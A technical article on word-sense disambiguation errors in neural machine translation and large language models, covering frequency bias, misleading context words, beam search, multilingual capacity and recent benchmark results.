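Translation also seems to depend on a small part of an LLM. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some of the attention heads most important for translation attend mainly to the source words. This resembles cross-attention in an NMT system. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) tested three model families in 20 translation directions. They found one small set of heads that controls the target language and another that preserves the sentence's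 meaning. Disabling either set disrupted its function. The study concerns the meaning of whole sentences, so it doesn't show whether the same heads carry the sense of a single ambiguous word.

The clearest example of a changed vector leading to a different sense comes from Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*. They studied EuroLLM-1.7B, a small multilingual LLM, as it translated single nouns. To find out whether languages share an internal representation of a concept, they did the following:

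1. They had the model translate words for one concept, such as "mill", between several pairs of languages.
2. They recorded the vectors at the last token of each source word, from an intermediate layer onward, and averaged them over the language pairs.
3. They had the model translate a different word, such as the Estonian for "skirt", into a language they had left out of the average, such as French.
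4. During this translation, they replaced the vectors for "skirt" with the average for "mill".

If the model then writes *moulin*, the French for "mill", the averaged vectors must represent the concept in a form that works across languages. For most of the language pairs tested, this method produced the intended word at least about as often as ordinary translation did.

Using the averaged vectors also changed the sense of some ambiguous words. The model normally translated French *avocat*, which can mean a lawyer or an avocado, as "avocado". With the averaged vectors, it wrote "attorney". Its translation of Spanish *mañana* likewise changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Körner and colleagues explain that averaging removes ambiguities found in only some languages and leaves the "dominant shared sense".

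"Dominant" here means the sense that the averaged words have in common, which need not be the most frequent one. The experiment left French, and therefore *avocat*, out of the average. The vectors that produced "attorney" came from words in other languages, such as Spanish *abogado*, which means a lawyer but never an avocado. The result shows that the model could already produce "attorney" and that the vectors at the source word determined whether it did. It doesn't show that a multilingual model drifts toward common senses on its own, because the researchers did the averaging themselves and the nouns had no sentence around them.

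## Why does the more common sense win?

The more common sense wins mainly because it appears far more often in the training data, so a translation system needs strong evidence from the sentence to rate a rare sense as more likely. Sometimes the system gets the word wrong even when that evidence is there. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training data, the search for the most probable translation, and the limited size of the network. The evidence is strongest for the training data.

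### How much evidence a rare sense needs

Suppose, as an illustration, that a sense accounts for 2% of a word's uses. Suppose also that the surrounding words are ten times as likely to appear with that sense as with the word's other uses. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before reading the sentence by the strength of the evidence:

(2 / 98) × 10 = 20 / 98

Odds of 20 to 98 give the rare sense a probability of 20/118, or about 17%. The context favours the rare sense ten to one, but the common sense is still almost five times as likely. If the writer means the rare sense in such a sentence, a system that outputs the most likely word is wrong every time. The context would have to favour the rare sense by more than 49 to one to make it the more likely one. For a sense with 20% of the uses, more than four to one would be enough.

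Several clues together can make the rarer sense more likely. "Poured" and "whiskey" both suggest that "shot" means a drink. If each clue favored that sense by ten to one and the two were independent, together they would favor it by 100 to one, which would raise its probability from 2% to 67%. But people who write about whiskey often write about pouring it, so the second clue adds less than the first.

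This calculation assumes that each sense has a single translation, but synonyms split a sense's probability between them. If the drink sense of "shot" has a probability of 60%, split equally between Italian *goccio* and *bicchierino*, each word gets 30%. *Sparo* (gunshot), with 40%, is then the most likely word even though its sense is less likely.

During training, a neural network's penalty is lowest, on average, when its probabilities match how often each translation occurs in similar contexts. Training therefore pushes the network toward those frequencies, although the network doesn't apply Bayes' rule as a separate step. If the rare translation is correct in 17% of similar training sentences, the best probability the network can assign it is 17%.

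### Weak context and underused context

Choosing the more frequent sense is a sensible default when the context is weak. In the illustration, it is right 83% of the time, while picking senses at random in proportion to their probabilities would be right only 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²).

Because of this default, a sense that writers intend in 17% of such sentences never appears in the translations. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes a similar effect, in which both statistical and neural systems favour frequent words and grammatical forms. In one experiment with repeated rounds of training, the French feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared.

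The default also depends on the training text having the same mix of senses as the text being translated. Suppose a sense accounts for 2% of a word's uses in the training text but half of its uses in a shipping newspaper. With evidence favoring that sense by ten to one, its true probability in the newspaper is 91%, but the system would put it at 17%. Irvine, Morgan and colleagues studied this kind of mismatch in *Measuring Machine Translation Errors in New Domains*, using an older phrase-based system trained on parliamentary text and tested on four other kinds of text, including news, medicine and science. In a medical phrase about how to give a drug, such a system translated French *mode* as "fashion" instead of "method".

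A system fails in a different way when it chooses the common sense even though the sentence makes the intended one clear to any reader. *Reducing Disambiguation Biases in NMT by Leveraging Explicit Word Sense Information* (Campolungo, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The energy comes from a distant plant." In January 2022, Google Translate and DeepL both translated "plant" into Italian as *pianta* (a plant that grows) instead of *impianto* (an industrial plant), even though "energy" should have been enough to rule out *pianta*.

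Most errors on DiBiMT are probably of this kind, because its annotators rejected sentences that left the sense unclear. One sentence they kept describes a woman "checking out the apples" that a customer has placed on a conveyer belt. The words "customer" and "conveyer belt" place the scene at a supermarket till, but according to Martelli and colleagues, most systems got the sentence wrong in every target language, and several used verbs for examining something. However, the annotators already knew the intended sense when they judged each sentence, which could have made some sentences look clearer than they are.

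LLMs sometimes translate a word by its familiar meaning even when the prompt defines it differently. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested how nine LLMs translated words that the prompt had given a new, conflicting meaning. The models used the new meaning in 75% of responses and the familiar one in 19%. They used the new meaning less often for high-frequency words (71%) than for low-frequency ones (79%), which suggests that a familiar meaning is harder to override when the model has seen the word more often. The difference is modest, and the larger models used the new meaning almost every time in at least some of the tests.

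### Words that point to the wrong sense

A sentence can contain words that are associated with the wrong sense. Google Translate correctly rendered "John met his wife in the spring of 1988" in German, but when the sentence said "the hot spring of 1988", it wrote *Quelle*, a spring of water. The example comes from Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020), in *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*. They suspected that systems rely too heavily on which words happened to occur together in training, and tested whether those patterns predict errors:

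1. They chose about a hundred English nouns with unrelated meanings that German translates with different nouns, and grouped the German translations by sense.
2. They trained Transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks on 15 million sentence pairs from film subtitles. They trained another set on 4.9 million pairs from parliamentary debates, news commentary and websites.
3. In the training data, they counted how often each English word occurred in the same sentence as each sense of a noun. They call such a word an attractor of that sense. "Summer" and "winter" are attractors of the season sense of "spring", and "hot" and "water" are attractors of the water sense.
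4. They gave each sense s a score in each test sentence S by averaging the counts over the sentence's n words:

bias(S, s) = (1/n) × Σ count(wᵢ, s)

They then subtracted the correct sense's score from the highest score of any wrong sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the words in a ten-word sentence have occurred 4,000 times in total with the water sense of "spring" and 1,000 times with the season. The scores are 400 and 100. If the season is correct, the sentence has a bias of 300 toward the wrong sense.

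The bias scores predicted errors well. When a sentence the Transformer got wrong is paired with one it got right, the wrong one has the higher bias score about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sentence length made almost no difference, so extra words alone did not help.

Emelin and colleagues then compared the 3,000 most biased sentences in each collection with 3,000 random ones. The Transformers chose the right sense in up to 96% of the random sentences but only 77% to 82% of the biased ones. Across all the networks, the error rate was up to 6.1 times as high on the biased sentences as on the random ones.

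Part of this effect comes from how rare the correct sense is. A word like "the" occurs with every sense of a noun, but most often with the most common one, so the counts favour common senses in any sentence. To check this, the team made another set of 3,000 sentences by giving priority to each noun's rarest sense. This set shared 73% of its sentences with the biased set for the subtitles and 64% for the other collection.

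An alternative version of the score reduces this problem by dividing by the frequencies of both the word and the sense:

P(w, s) / (P(w) × P(s))

The ratio is 1 if a word and a sense occur together only as often as expected by chance, no matter how rare the sense is. The ratio predicted the Transformers' errors almost as well as the raw counts (correlations of about 0.68 and 0.70, respectively), so misleading words seem to matter in addition to rarity. The two effects are still not fully separate, because a word scores zero for any sense it has never occurred with, and a rare sense has many such words.

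Some of the biased sentences were unclear to people too. Two bilingual judges read a sample and chose between the answer key's sense of the noun and another sense. They disagreed with the key about 11% of the time. Some of the human translations behind the key contain wrong-sense errors, so the judges may have been right in some of these cases. A perfect reader might therefore score about 89%, which is 7 to 12 points above the Transformers.

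Campolungo and colleagues ran a dedicated word-sense disambiguation (WSD) system on 1,847 of the biased sentences. It chose the wrong sense in 13.7% of them, compared with 11.9% for their own Transformer translation system. The Transformer was trained on the same kind of text as the test sentences, while the WSD system was trained on 1960s text and dictionary definitions. Information about which senses are common in a given kind of text seems to help even on sentences chosen to be misleading.

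### Changing the sense with one adjective

A correlation between misleading words and errors doesn't prove that the words cause the errors. Emelin and colleagues tested this more directly by adding or replacing an adjective in a sentence and checking whether the translation of the ambiguous noun changed. They used only adjectives that had described the noun in its correct sense somewhere in the training data. For instance, "huge" is a plausible adjective for a baseball "bat", but "flying" is not. They also discarded a changed sentence if a language model found it much less natural than the original.

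A change counted as a success only if the system had translated the noun correctly before the adjective was added and then switched to the sense associated with the adjective. For example, "opens the boot" gave German *Kofferraum* (the boot of a car), but "opens the large boot" gave *Stiefel* (footwear). "Worked out all the bugs" gave *Fehler* (errors), but "all the nasty bugs" gave *Käfer* (beetles).

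The team tested the 10,000 most promising changes for each collection. Between 4.6% and 24.4% of them succeeded, depending on the network and the kind of text. These rates were up to 4.25 times as high as for changes picked at random, so the association between adjective and sense seems to affect which sense the system chooses. But most translations did not change, even though the team had selected the adjectives for their misleading associations. The systems must also have used other evidence in the sentence.

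The judges made errors about as often on the changed sentences (11.2%) as on the unchanged ones, which suggests that the adjectives did not generally make the sense less clear. But the judges saw a random sample of the changes, most of which had not led the systems to choose the wrong sense. The changes that did may have made the sense less clear. In one of these, "I'm just gonna write a high note", the system translated "note" as a musical note rather than a written one, and a human translator might well do the same.

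The training data also does not fully determine which sentences fail. Emelin and colleagues trained a second Transformer on the same data with the same settings but different random starting values. Of the changes that caused errors in at least one Transformer, only 25% caused errors in both on subtitles, and only 12% on the other collection. The overlap should have been much larger if word associations in the data were the whole explanation, so chance differences between training runs evidently decide many borderline cases.

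### Senses missing from the training data

A system has no direct way to learn a translation that never appears in its parallel corpus. Hangya, Liu and colleagues measured this problem in *Improving Machine Translation of Rare and Unseen Word Senses* (2021). They took the English-to-German training data from MuCoW, the test with automatically built word lists, and removed every sentence pair that contained the rarest sense of a test word. This cut the data from 3.0 million pairs to 2.9 million. They trained an ordinary Transformer on the rest, and it had an F1-score of 17 out of 100 on the missing senses.

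The score was not zero, perhaps because a system can learn a German word from other English words. It might learn *Ufer* from "shore", for example, and then use it for "bank" in a similar sentence. The automatic word lists may also have accepted some translations by accident.

In another version of the data, Hangya and colleagues kept all the sentence pairs without an ambiguous word but only a random tenth of the pairs with one. Each sense then appeared about a tenth as often, but its share of the word's uses stayed roughly the same. The F1-score was 36 for senses with up to 20% of a word's uses and 61 for those with 20% to 40%. When Raganato and colleagues trained a Transformer on the full data in 2020, it scored 47 and 71 on the same groups.

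This comparison helps show whether a system needs many examples of a sense or only a large share of the word's uses, which Rios and colleagues' 2017 results left open. The shares barely changed, yet the scores fell by about ten points, so the number of examples seems to matter in its own right. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two teams trained their systems separately. But a weaker training method is unlikely to explain the drop, since Hangya and colleagues' method gave better translations overall on the full data.

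Even a clear context helps little when examples are scarce. One test sentence reads "Working men, kneeling on the banks, washed their bare arms in the water." The system trained on the reduced data translated "banks" as *Banken* (financial institutions) and "arms" as *Waffen* (weapons). In "the soldiers of the watch", the system that had never seen the right sense translated "watch" as *Uhr* (a timepiece).

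In their 2018 study of attention, Tang and colleagues also linked errors to a lack of training examples. About 81% of their Transformer's errors involved senses that occurred fewer than 2,000 times in its training data. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their test deliberately includes many rare senses. Without knowing what share of all test items involved such senses, we can't tell how much higher the error rate was for them.

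Developers can also add bias to the training data themselves. Some first train a system to restore text in which a program has replaced some words with dictionary translations. Iyer, Barba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Code-Switching with Word Senses for Pretraining in Neural Machine Translation* that these programs ignore word senses. In the whiskey sentence, such a program could replace "shot" with *sparo*, which would teach the system to associate the word for a gunshot with a drink.

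### Rare words in the output

A system may also avoid a correct translation because the target word itself is rare. At each step, the decoder scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the token's vector e with a vector h that represents its current state:

score = h · e = |h| × |e| × cos θ

Here |h| and |e| are the vectors' lengths and θ is the angle between them. *On Long-Tailed Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives two reasons why rare tokens get low scores. Their vectors tend to be shorter, and because training adjusts them less often, they end up in a different region from common tokens with similar meanings, which makes the angle less favourable.

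As an invented example, suppose |h| is 10 and the vectors for a common token and a rare token both have a cosine of 0.5 with h. If the common token's vector has length 1.0 and the rare token's has length 0.8, their scores are 5 and 4. After softmax, the common token is 2.7 times as likely, only because its vector is longer.

The rarity of the correct translation can explain some wrong-sense errors but not all, because a rare sense often has a common translation. Campolungo and colleagues' Transformer translated "the fall of 2008" into German as *Fall*, which can mean the act of falling, instead of *Herbst* (autumn). *Herbst* is an everyday word that must have appeared often in the training data as a translation of "autumn". More likely, the system had learned a stronger connection between "fall" and *Fall* than between "fall" and *Herbst*.

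### Does the search miss good translations?

A model could give the right translation a high probability and still fail to output it, because beam search usually keeps only a few partial translations at a time and may discard the right one after its first few words. A wider beam keeps more of them, which should make this error less likely, but *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that widening the beam improved early neural systems' translations only up to a point, after which they got worse.

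Martelli and colleagues tested beam width on DiBiMT with nine free translation systems. They first scored the translation that each system considered most probable, as usual. They then looked through all the translations left in the beam at the end and counted an item as correct if any of them had a good translation of the ambiguous word. Six of the systems are shown here, with the average of all nine:

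| System | Beam of 1, most probable | Beam of 100, most probable | Beam of 100, best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (1.3 billion, distilled) | 52% | 54% | 68% |
| NLLB-200 (600 million) | 39% | 40% | 56% |
| OPUS, one language pair | 35% | 36% | 57% |
| M2M100 (1.2 billion) | 31% | 31% | 47% |
| M2M100 (418 million) | 25% | 25% | 38% |
| OPUS, multilingual | 20% | 21% | 26% |
| Average of nine systems | 36% | 37% | 51% |

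Widening the beam from 1 to 100 raised average accuracy by only about one point, but picking the best translation from the wide beam would have raised it by 15. The wide beam therefore contained many good translations that the systems didn't output because they gave bad ones a higher probability. In the earlier whiskey example, which used invented numbers, a wider beam was enough to find *un goccio*, but such cases seem to be uncommon in practice.

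A wide beam can also miss the most probable translation, because more partial translations compete at each step. In about 64% of cases, the most probable translation that Martelli and colleagues found did not come from the beam of 100. They therefore pooled the 126 translations from all four beam widths they tried (1, 5, 20 and 100) and scored the most probable one, but average accuracy was still only 37%. The search causes very few of the errors, at least in these systems.

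The 15-point gain probably overstates how well the systems can translate these words, because one of a hundred translations may contain a good word by luck. Some items whose single translation matched neither word list also had a match among the hundred, so the percentages don't all cover the same items. Even with the best choice from the beam of 100, the systems had no good translation for 32% to 74% of the items that counted.

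Beam search can also affect models trained on its output. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's translations, a method called distillation. According to *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), this typically amplifies the larger model's biases, because beam search overproduces the most likely tokens. Training on several translations of each sentence reduced gender bias, and it helped more when the larger model had sampled them at random according to their probabilities.

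That experiment did not measure word senses, and distillation does not necessarily make wrong-sense errors more common. On DiBiMT, the distilled NLLB-200 model with 1.3 billion parameters was 54% accurate, compared with 51% for an ordinary NLLB-200 model of the same size. The benefit of learning from a larger model may have outweighed any bias that distillation added.

### Do more languages leave less room for rare senses?

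Martelli and colleagues suggest that a multilingual system gives up rare senses to make room for more languages, a trade-off they call "budgeting". Their main evidence is that the multilingual OPUS model was only 20% accurate on DiBiMT, compared with 36% for the single-pair models, although it is about the same size and apparently learned from their combined data. It did worse in all seven languages they could compare, by 12 points (Spanish and Dutch) to 25 points (Chinese).

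The beam experiment gives some support to this idea. Choosing the best of a hundred translations raised the single-pair models' accuracy from 35% to 57%, because many good translations were further down their lists. The multilingual model's accuracy rose only from 20% to 26%. That model seems not to have learned many of these translations well enough to produce them at all.

Budgeting should hurt rare senses more than common ones, but the evidence for that is mixed. When the score gives more weight to rare senses, the multilingual model loses 28% of its accuracy, only slightly more than the 24% the single-pair models lose. Probes of the encoders show a clearer pattern: the gap is 13 points on DiBiMT but only 6 on ordinary text, where common senses are correct more often. The multilingual model may also be a worse translator in general. About 52% of its translations matched neither word list,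 twice the share for the single-pair models, so the two accuracy figures also cover quite different sets of sentences.

The number of languages a model covers can't be decisive by itself. NLLB-200 covers about 200, yet even its smallest version beats the single-pair OPUS models, by 41% to 36%. That version has 600 million parameters, or about 3 million per language, while each OPUS model has 74 million for one pair. The division is crude because languages can share parameters, but if a shortage of parameters were the whole explanation, the OPUS models should still have won. NLLB-200 also had different training data, including sentence pairs made by machine translation. Martelli and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of budgeting from differences in data and training methods. A fairer test would train networks of the same size on the same amount of data per language and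 change only the number of languages.

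## Do large language models still choose wrong senses?

Large language models (LLMs) still choose wrong senses, but the best of them probably make this mistake much less often than the translation systems of a few years ago. Given a list of an English word's senses, the leading models in 2026 pick the right one about 95% of the time. How well they translate rare senses is less certain. GPT-4 got about 30% of the DiBiMT sentences wrong, but it is now an old model, and a 2025 test of newer systems had only ten items on ambiguous words.

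Martelli and colleagues report that in February 2023 ChatGPT translated "Bark the roof of a hut" into Italian as *Sbucciare la corteccia del tetto di una capanna*, which means peeling the bark off the roof. The English sentence is about covering the roof with bark. The verb "bark" can mean either, so this is an ordinary wrong-sense error.

### Why untranslated text should help

A translation system learns mainly from parallel corpora, which can be noisy or cover few subjects. In *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Iyer, Chen and Birch (2023) reasoned that LLMs might handle rare senses better because they learn from a wider variety of untranslated text.

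Suppose, with invented numbers, that "call" occurs 10,000 times in a parallel corpus and 10 million times in an LLM's training text, and that 0.2% of these uses are about ships stopping at ports. The translation system then has 20 examples of that sense and the LLM has 20,000, but for both the initial odds are 499 to 1 against it. The LLM has enough examples to learn how strongly words like "ship" and "Honolulu" indicate the sense. If these words together are 2,000 times as likely to appear with this sense as with the others, its probability rises to about 80%. The translation system's 20 examples may not include "Honolulu" at all, so it will probably underestimate how strongly the context favours this sense.

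Learning to predict the next word also pushes an LLM to distinguish senses that a translation system can confuse without mistranslating, such as the two senses of French *intérêt* that both translate as "interest" in English. The LLM has to predict what follows the word, and a sentence about a loan continues differently from one about a hobby.

Besides the English sense, a model must learn that in Italian a ship *fa scalo* in a port, and must connect that phrase with the English "call". It can learn the phrase from Italian text. The connection could come from translations that happen to be in its training data, or from the kind of shared representation that Körner and colleagues found in a small multilingual model. If the model was trained on little Italian, its English training will not supply the missing words. Iyer and colleagues also saw a possible drawback in LLMs, which might favor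 fluent translations over accurate ones.

### LLMs against translation systems in 2023

Iyer and colleagues tested large language models on the 2022 version of DiBiMT. The models included Meta's LLaMA; BLOOM, an open model that covers 46 languages; and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained further to follow instructions. For comparison, they ran DeepL and Google Translate on 24 July 2023, along with several free translation systems.

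The table gives the accuracy of the largest models. Each prompt gave five randomly chosen sample translations before the test sentence. An asterisk marks a language that the LLM's developers did not deliberately include in its training text.

| System | Spanish | Italian | Chinese | Russian | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 64% | 65% | 58% | 68% | 77% |
| Google Translate | 55% | 54% | 52% | 62% | 67% |
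| NLLB-200 (54 billion) | 61% | 67% | 48% | 68% | 68% |
| LLaMA (65 billion) | 61% | 63% | 42%* | 66% | 63% |
| BLOOM (176 billion) | 66% | 46%* | 62% | 43%* | 38%* |
| BLOOMZ (176 billion) | 69% | 49%* | 63% | 53%* | 45%* |

BLOOMZ beat DeepL by about five points in both Spanish and Chinese. DeepL's Chinese translation of "The horse had a blaze between its eyes" put a flame between the horse's eyes, while BLOOMZ's correctly described a white line.

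In German, though, BLOOMZ scored 32 points below DeepL. It scored 69% in Spanish and 45% in German. The English sentences come from the same benchmark for every language, so a failure to understand the English can't explain that gap. The model was probably trained on too little German to learn the right words.

BLOOM is a better test than BLOOMZ of whether untranslated text helps, because BLOOMZ's instruction training, which BLOOM did not have, included translated sentences. BLOOM also beat DeepL, by two points in Spanish and three in Chinese, which fits the idea that untranslated text helps.

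Model size may also explain some of this. BLOOM has more than three times as many parameters as the largest NLLB-200 model. The smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 49% over the five languages, while an NLLB-200 model with 3.3 billion averaged 53%. The LLM's broader training text did not fully make up for what the dedicated system learned from translations.

### Showing the model the right sense

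Iyer and colleagues then tried to improve the LLMs by choosing the sample translations more carefully. A word sense disambiguation (WSD) program labelled the senses of the words in each test sentence, and the researchers picked the word with the most senses. They searched 1.8 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament for other uses of that word in the same sense, and put up to five matching pairs in the prompt.

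With five such examples, BLOOMZ rose from 69% to 71% in Spanish. The large LLaMA model rose from 61% to 64% in Spanish and from 63% to 65% in Italian. The smallest LLaMA gained about four points in Italian but lost two in Spanish.

These gains are surprisingly small, since the examples should often have contained the word the model needed. One possible reason is that the WSD program is itself biased toward common senses. If it labelled a rare sense as a common one, the model would have received five translations of the wrong meaning. A shortage of examples is a less likely reason, because the search found all five more than 90% of the time.

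The team also fine-tuned three smaller LLMs by training them further on 100,000 chosen sentence pairs, half with highly polysemous words and half with rare senses. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with instruction training, rose from 50% to 63% in Spanish and from 45% to 60% in Italian. BLOOM's smallest version improved by two points in Spanish and nine in Italian, but the smallest BLOOMZ got slightly worse in both.

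The fine-tuning may simply have taught Alpaca to translate better, so its gain on DiBiMT can't be attributed purely to choosing senses better. Alpaca's earlier instruction training was entirely in English, and the fine-tuning also raised its scores on a version of BLEU for ordinary sentences, from 23.9 to 27.4 in Spanish and from 23.3 to 29.2 in Italian.

### GPT-4 on DiBiMT

GPT-4 did somewhat better than any of these models. Navigli reports that it translated the ambiguous word suitably in about 70% of cases on DiBiMT, and in about 60% for some languages. DeepL scored 66% on the enlarged benchmark. The difference between GPT-4 and DeepL is small enough that it could depend on which translations matched the word lists.

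Martelli and colleagues finished revising their article in July 2024, so its GPT-4 translations are at least two years old. GPT-4's score is a useful record of what an early, very large LLM could do, but not a useful estimate of how current models perform.

GPT-4 had similar difficulty with words that English speakers might not consider ambiguous. For *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation* (2024), native speakers of nine languages helped build a set of 1,377 sentence pairs in which the other language divides up a concept differently from English. GPT-4 was the best system tested, with accuracy ranging from 67% to 85% depending on the language. Written rules about when to use each word improved the weaker models substantially, and some then matched or beat GPT-4.

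### Choosing a sense from a list

Researchers have tested newer LLMs more thoroughly on word-sense disambiguation than on translating ambiguous words. In these tests, the model gets an English sentence and must pick the definition that fits a word in it from a list. Early results were modest. In a study by Yae and colleagues, which Navigli summarises, GPT-4 chose correctly about 70% of the time and the largest Llama 2 model about 61%.

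Meconi and colleagues (2025) tested many more models in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Meanings?* According to *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, their best F1-score for GPT-4o was 83.2, compared with 83.0 for ConSeC, one of the strongest specialised WSD systems. These scores are roughly the percentage of correct answers. On a random sample of 400 items, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert scored 91.3.

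Many of GPT-4o's errors were minor. Navigli reports that it would nearly have matched the human if it had avoided only the serious ones, which a professional would be unlikely to make. Its score also depended on details unrelated to meaning. Rewording the prompt could change it by about five points, and the order of the definitions also affected it.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* tested 57 models on lexEN, a corrected version of the same benchmark. The best model got 95.6% right, and the three leading families of models were too close to separate statistically. To correct the benchmark, the team had a panel of models flag suspicious items, which three professional dictionary editors then reviewed independently. The team changed an answer only if at least two editors agreed, which led to 211 changed answers, and removed 56 items that had no answer.

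The rise from 83% to 95.6% is therefore partly due to corrections in the answer key. The same team's small WSD system, LENS, scored 87.4% with the earlier key and 90.5% with the corrected one. If other models gained as much, the corrections would account for about three points of the rise. This estimate is rough because LENS was trained on labels written by a model that also helped find the errors in the benchmark.

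The correction method could also favour LLMs slightly. It is good at finding items where the key was wrong and the models were right, but the panel had less reason to flag an item if a model and the key made the same mistake. However, memorising old answers from the web would not have helped a model with the 211 answers that changed.

The reviewers often disagreed about the hardest items. The team measured their agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

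κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two reviewers gave the same answer, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the hard items it was only 0.537. When the team merged closely related senses, the reviewers agreed more and the models scored higher. With merged senses, a top model did about as well as the experts on three of the four sense inventories tested, but with WordNet's finer senses it was still significantly worse.

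### What a high average can hide

The best model scored 95.6%, so it could not have made many errors on moderately uncommon senses. If lexEN has about the same mix of senses as the standard WSD tests, the most frequent sense is correct for 61% of its items and a less common sense is correct for the other 39%. Even if all the model's errors fell in that second group, it would still have been right on about 89% of those items (1 − 4.4/39).

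The average is much less informative about the rarest senses. If they made up 5% of the items, the 4.4% of items that the model got wrong could all be among them, giving an error rate of 88% on those senses. This probably didn't happen, but it can't be ruled out from the average alone.

Large language models, at least those of 2024 and 2025, score clearly lower on tests that concentrate on difficult senses. GPT-4o scored 77 on 42D, which has 370 items with rare or specialised senses from 42 subject areas. It scored 45.6 on hardEN, a set of 476 items chosen because the leading WSD systems had all missed them. Because of this selection, the hardEN score is not an error rate for ordinary text. Such a selection also tends to collect items with debatable answers, which would lower any model's score.

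The drop seems to occur partly because the model gives more weight to the senses it has seen most. *BALANCER* tested this by giving every candidate sense the same amount of evidence. Software searched the web for two example sentences per sense, checked that none were missing, and put them all in the prompt. GPT-4o's score on 42D rose from 76.8 to 86.0. The best result on hardEN was 67.

Adding examples did not always help. GPT-4o's score on 42D fell to 70.3 when the examples came from SemCor, which has far more examples of common senses than of rare ones. The method also removes unlikely senses before the search, so balanced examples may not explain the whole gain, but the contrast suggests that unbalanced examples can strengthen a model's preference for common senses.

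The same researchers saw a similar result when they fine-tuned small LLMs on sense-labelled text. Qwen3-4B improved from 66 to 76 on ordinary test items, but fell from 47 to 23 on 42D and from 34 to 10 on hardEN, apparently because it had learned which senses are usually right. Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. In *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026) trained models of about the same size to explain their choice of sense using the neighbouring words. The best ones performed about as well as GPT-4 Turbo on a test with many uncommon senses.

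In another experiment, Yae and colleagues replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one and offered the same definitions, so that only the context could identify the sense. GPT-4's accuracy dropped to about 56%. This shows that its scores on real words were not based on context alone, though a human reader would probably lose some accuracy too, since it helps to know which meanings of a word are common.

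### Why translating is harder than choosing

A multiple-choice test identifies the ambiguous word and includes the rare sense among the options. For "The ship will call in Honolulu tomorrow", the model would see a definition about stopping at a port alongside definitions about names and telephones, and would only have to pick the one that fits a ship. A translation request provides neither hint, so the model may miss the port sense. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* therefore treats its scores as an upper limit on what models achieve without a list of senses.

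The translator also has to produce the right word. Someone who understands "call" may not know the Italian phrase for it, and an LLM can have the same problem in a language it has seen little of. The model then has to choose that phrase over every other way of continuing the sentence, including translations of the common sense, which it has seen far more often. Some researchers try to make translation more like the multiple-choice test. Tran, Dabre and colleagues, in *Exploiting Word Sense Disambiguation in Large Language Models for Machine Translation*, put all of an ambiguous word's senses in the prompt.

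Translation is easier than WSD in one respect, though. A system that can't decide which musical sense of "bass" a writer intended can still write *bajo* in Spanish, but in a WSD test it has to pick one sense. A model could therefore translate more words correctly than its WSD score suggests, especially if it mostly confuses closely related senses.

Making a model choose from a list of definitions can also make it look worse than it is. When Meconi and colleagues let GPT-4o explain words in its own way, up to 96% of its explanations were suitable, compared with its 83% on the multiple-choice test. Some of its multiple-choice errors must therefore have come from WordNet's fine distinctions. But Navigli points out that the explanation test used ordinary text, in which most words have common senses. It does not show that GPT-4o could explain rare senses equally well.

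### Translation tests from 2025

In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested ten of the best systems from the 2025 WMT conference, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, on 465 items that resemble exercises for student translators. Hand-written rules automatically marked many translations right or wrong, and linguists judged the rest by the standards of a university translation course.

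Ambiguous words were the easiest of the 13 categories. Eight of the ten systems made no mistakes on them, and the average score was 97%, compared with 80% on idioms and other fixed expressions.

This is encouraging, but the category had only ten items. Together, the ten systems made three errors in a hundred translations. A perfect score on ten items is weak evidence about any one system. A system that was right 90% of the time would get all ten right in about a third of such tests (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and one that was right only 74% of the time would do so in about one test in twenty.

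The items may not have required rare senses either. Where a sentence allowed more than one interpretation, the linguists disregarded unusual readings in favour of the most expected one. This is a sensible rule for judging sentences without context, but it makes the test easier than DiBiMT for a system that prefers common meanings.

Wrong-sense errors can also appear outside the ambiguity category. Manakhimova and colleagues discuss one example among overly literal translations. In a sentence about persuading two senators to "sponsor the legislation", a typical system translated the verb with the Russian word *sponsor*, which normally refers to someone who provides money and rarely to someone who introduces a bill. This is also a wrong-sense error, because the English word has both meanings and the system expressed the wrong one.

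Small LLMs, at least, have more trouble with words whose meaning depends on the subject of the text. In *DMDTEval*, Man, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected such words from English and Chinese texts on education, law, news and science, and from spoken language. "System", for example, should be *tixi* (a framework) in a legal text but is often *xitong* in others. Qwen-2.5-7B, the best of the five small models they compared, translated only 41.5% of the ambiguous English words correctly into Chinese.

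Telling the model the text's subject raised accuracy to 44.6%. The best prompt, which also asked it to work in steps, reached 46.5%. When the model had to identify the subject itself, accuracy fell to 36.7%, probably because a wrong guess could lead it to the wrong translation. In a sentence about a "suicide contagion" on Wall Street, for instance, it translated "contagion" with a word for transmission in general.

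An accuracy of 41.5% probably makes the model look worse than it was. To find ambiguous words, Man and colleagues looked for English words that had different Chinese translations in different subjects. They checked the results by hand, but two translations can differ without expressing different senses. Some of the expected answers are also questionable. In science, the expected translation of "power" is *nengliang*, which means energy, although physicists distinguish power from energy in both Chinese and English.

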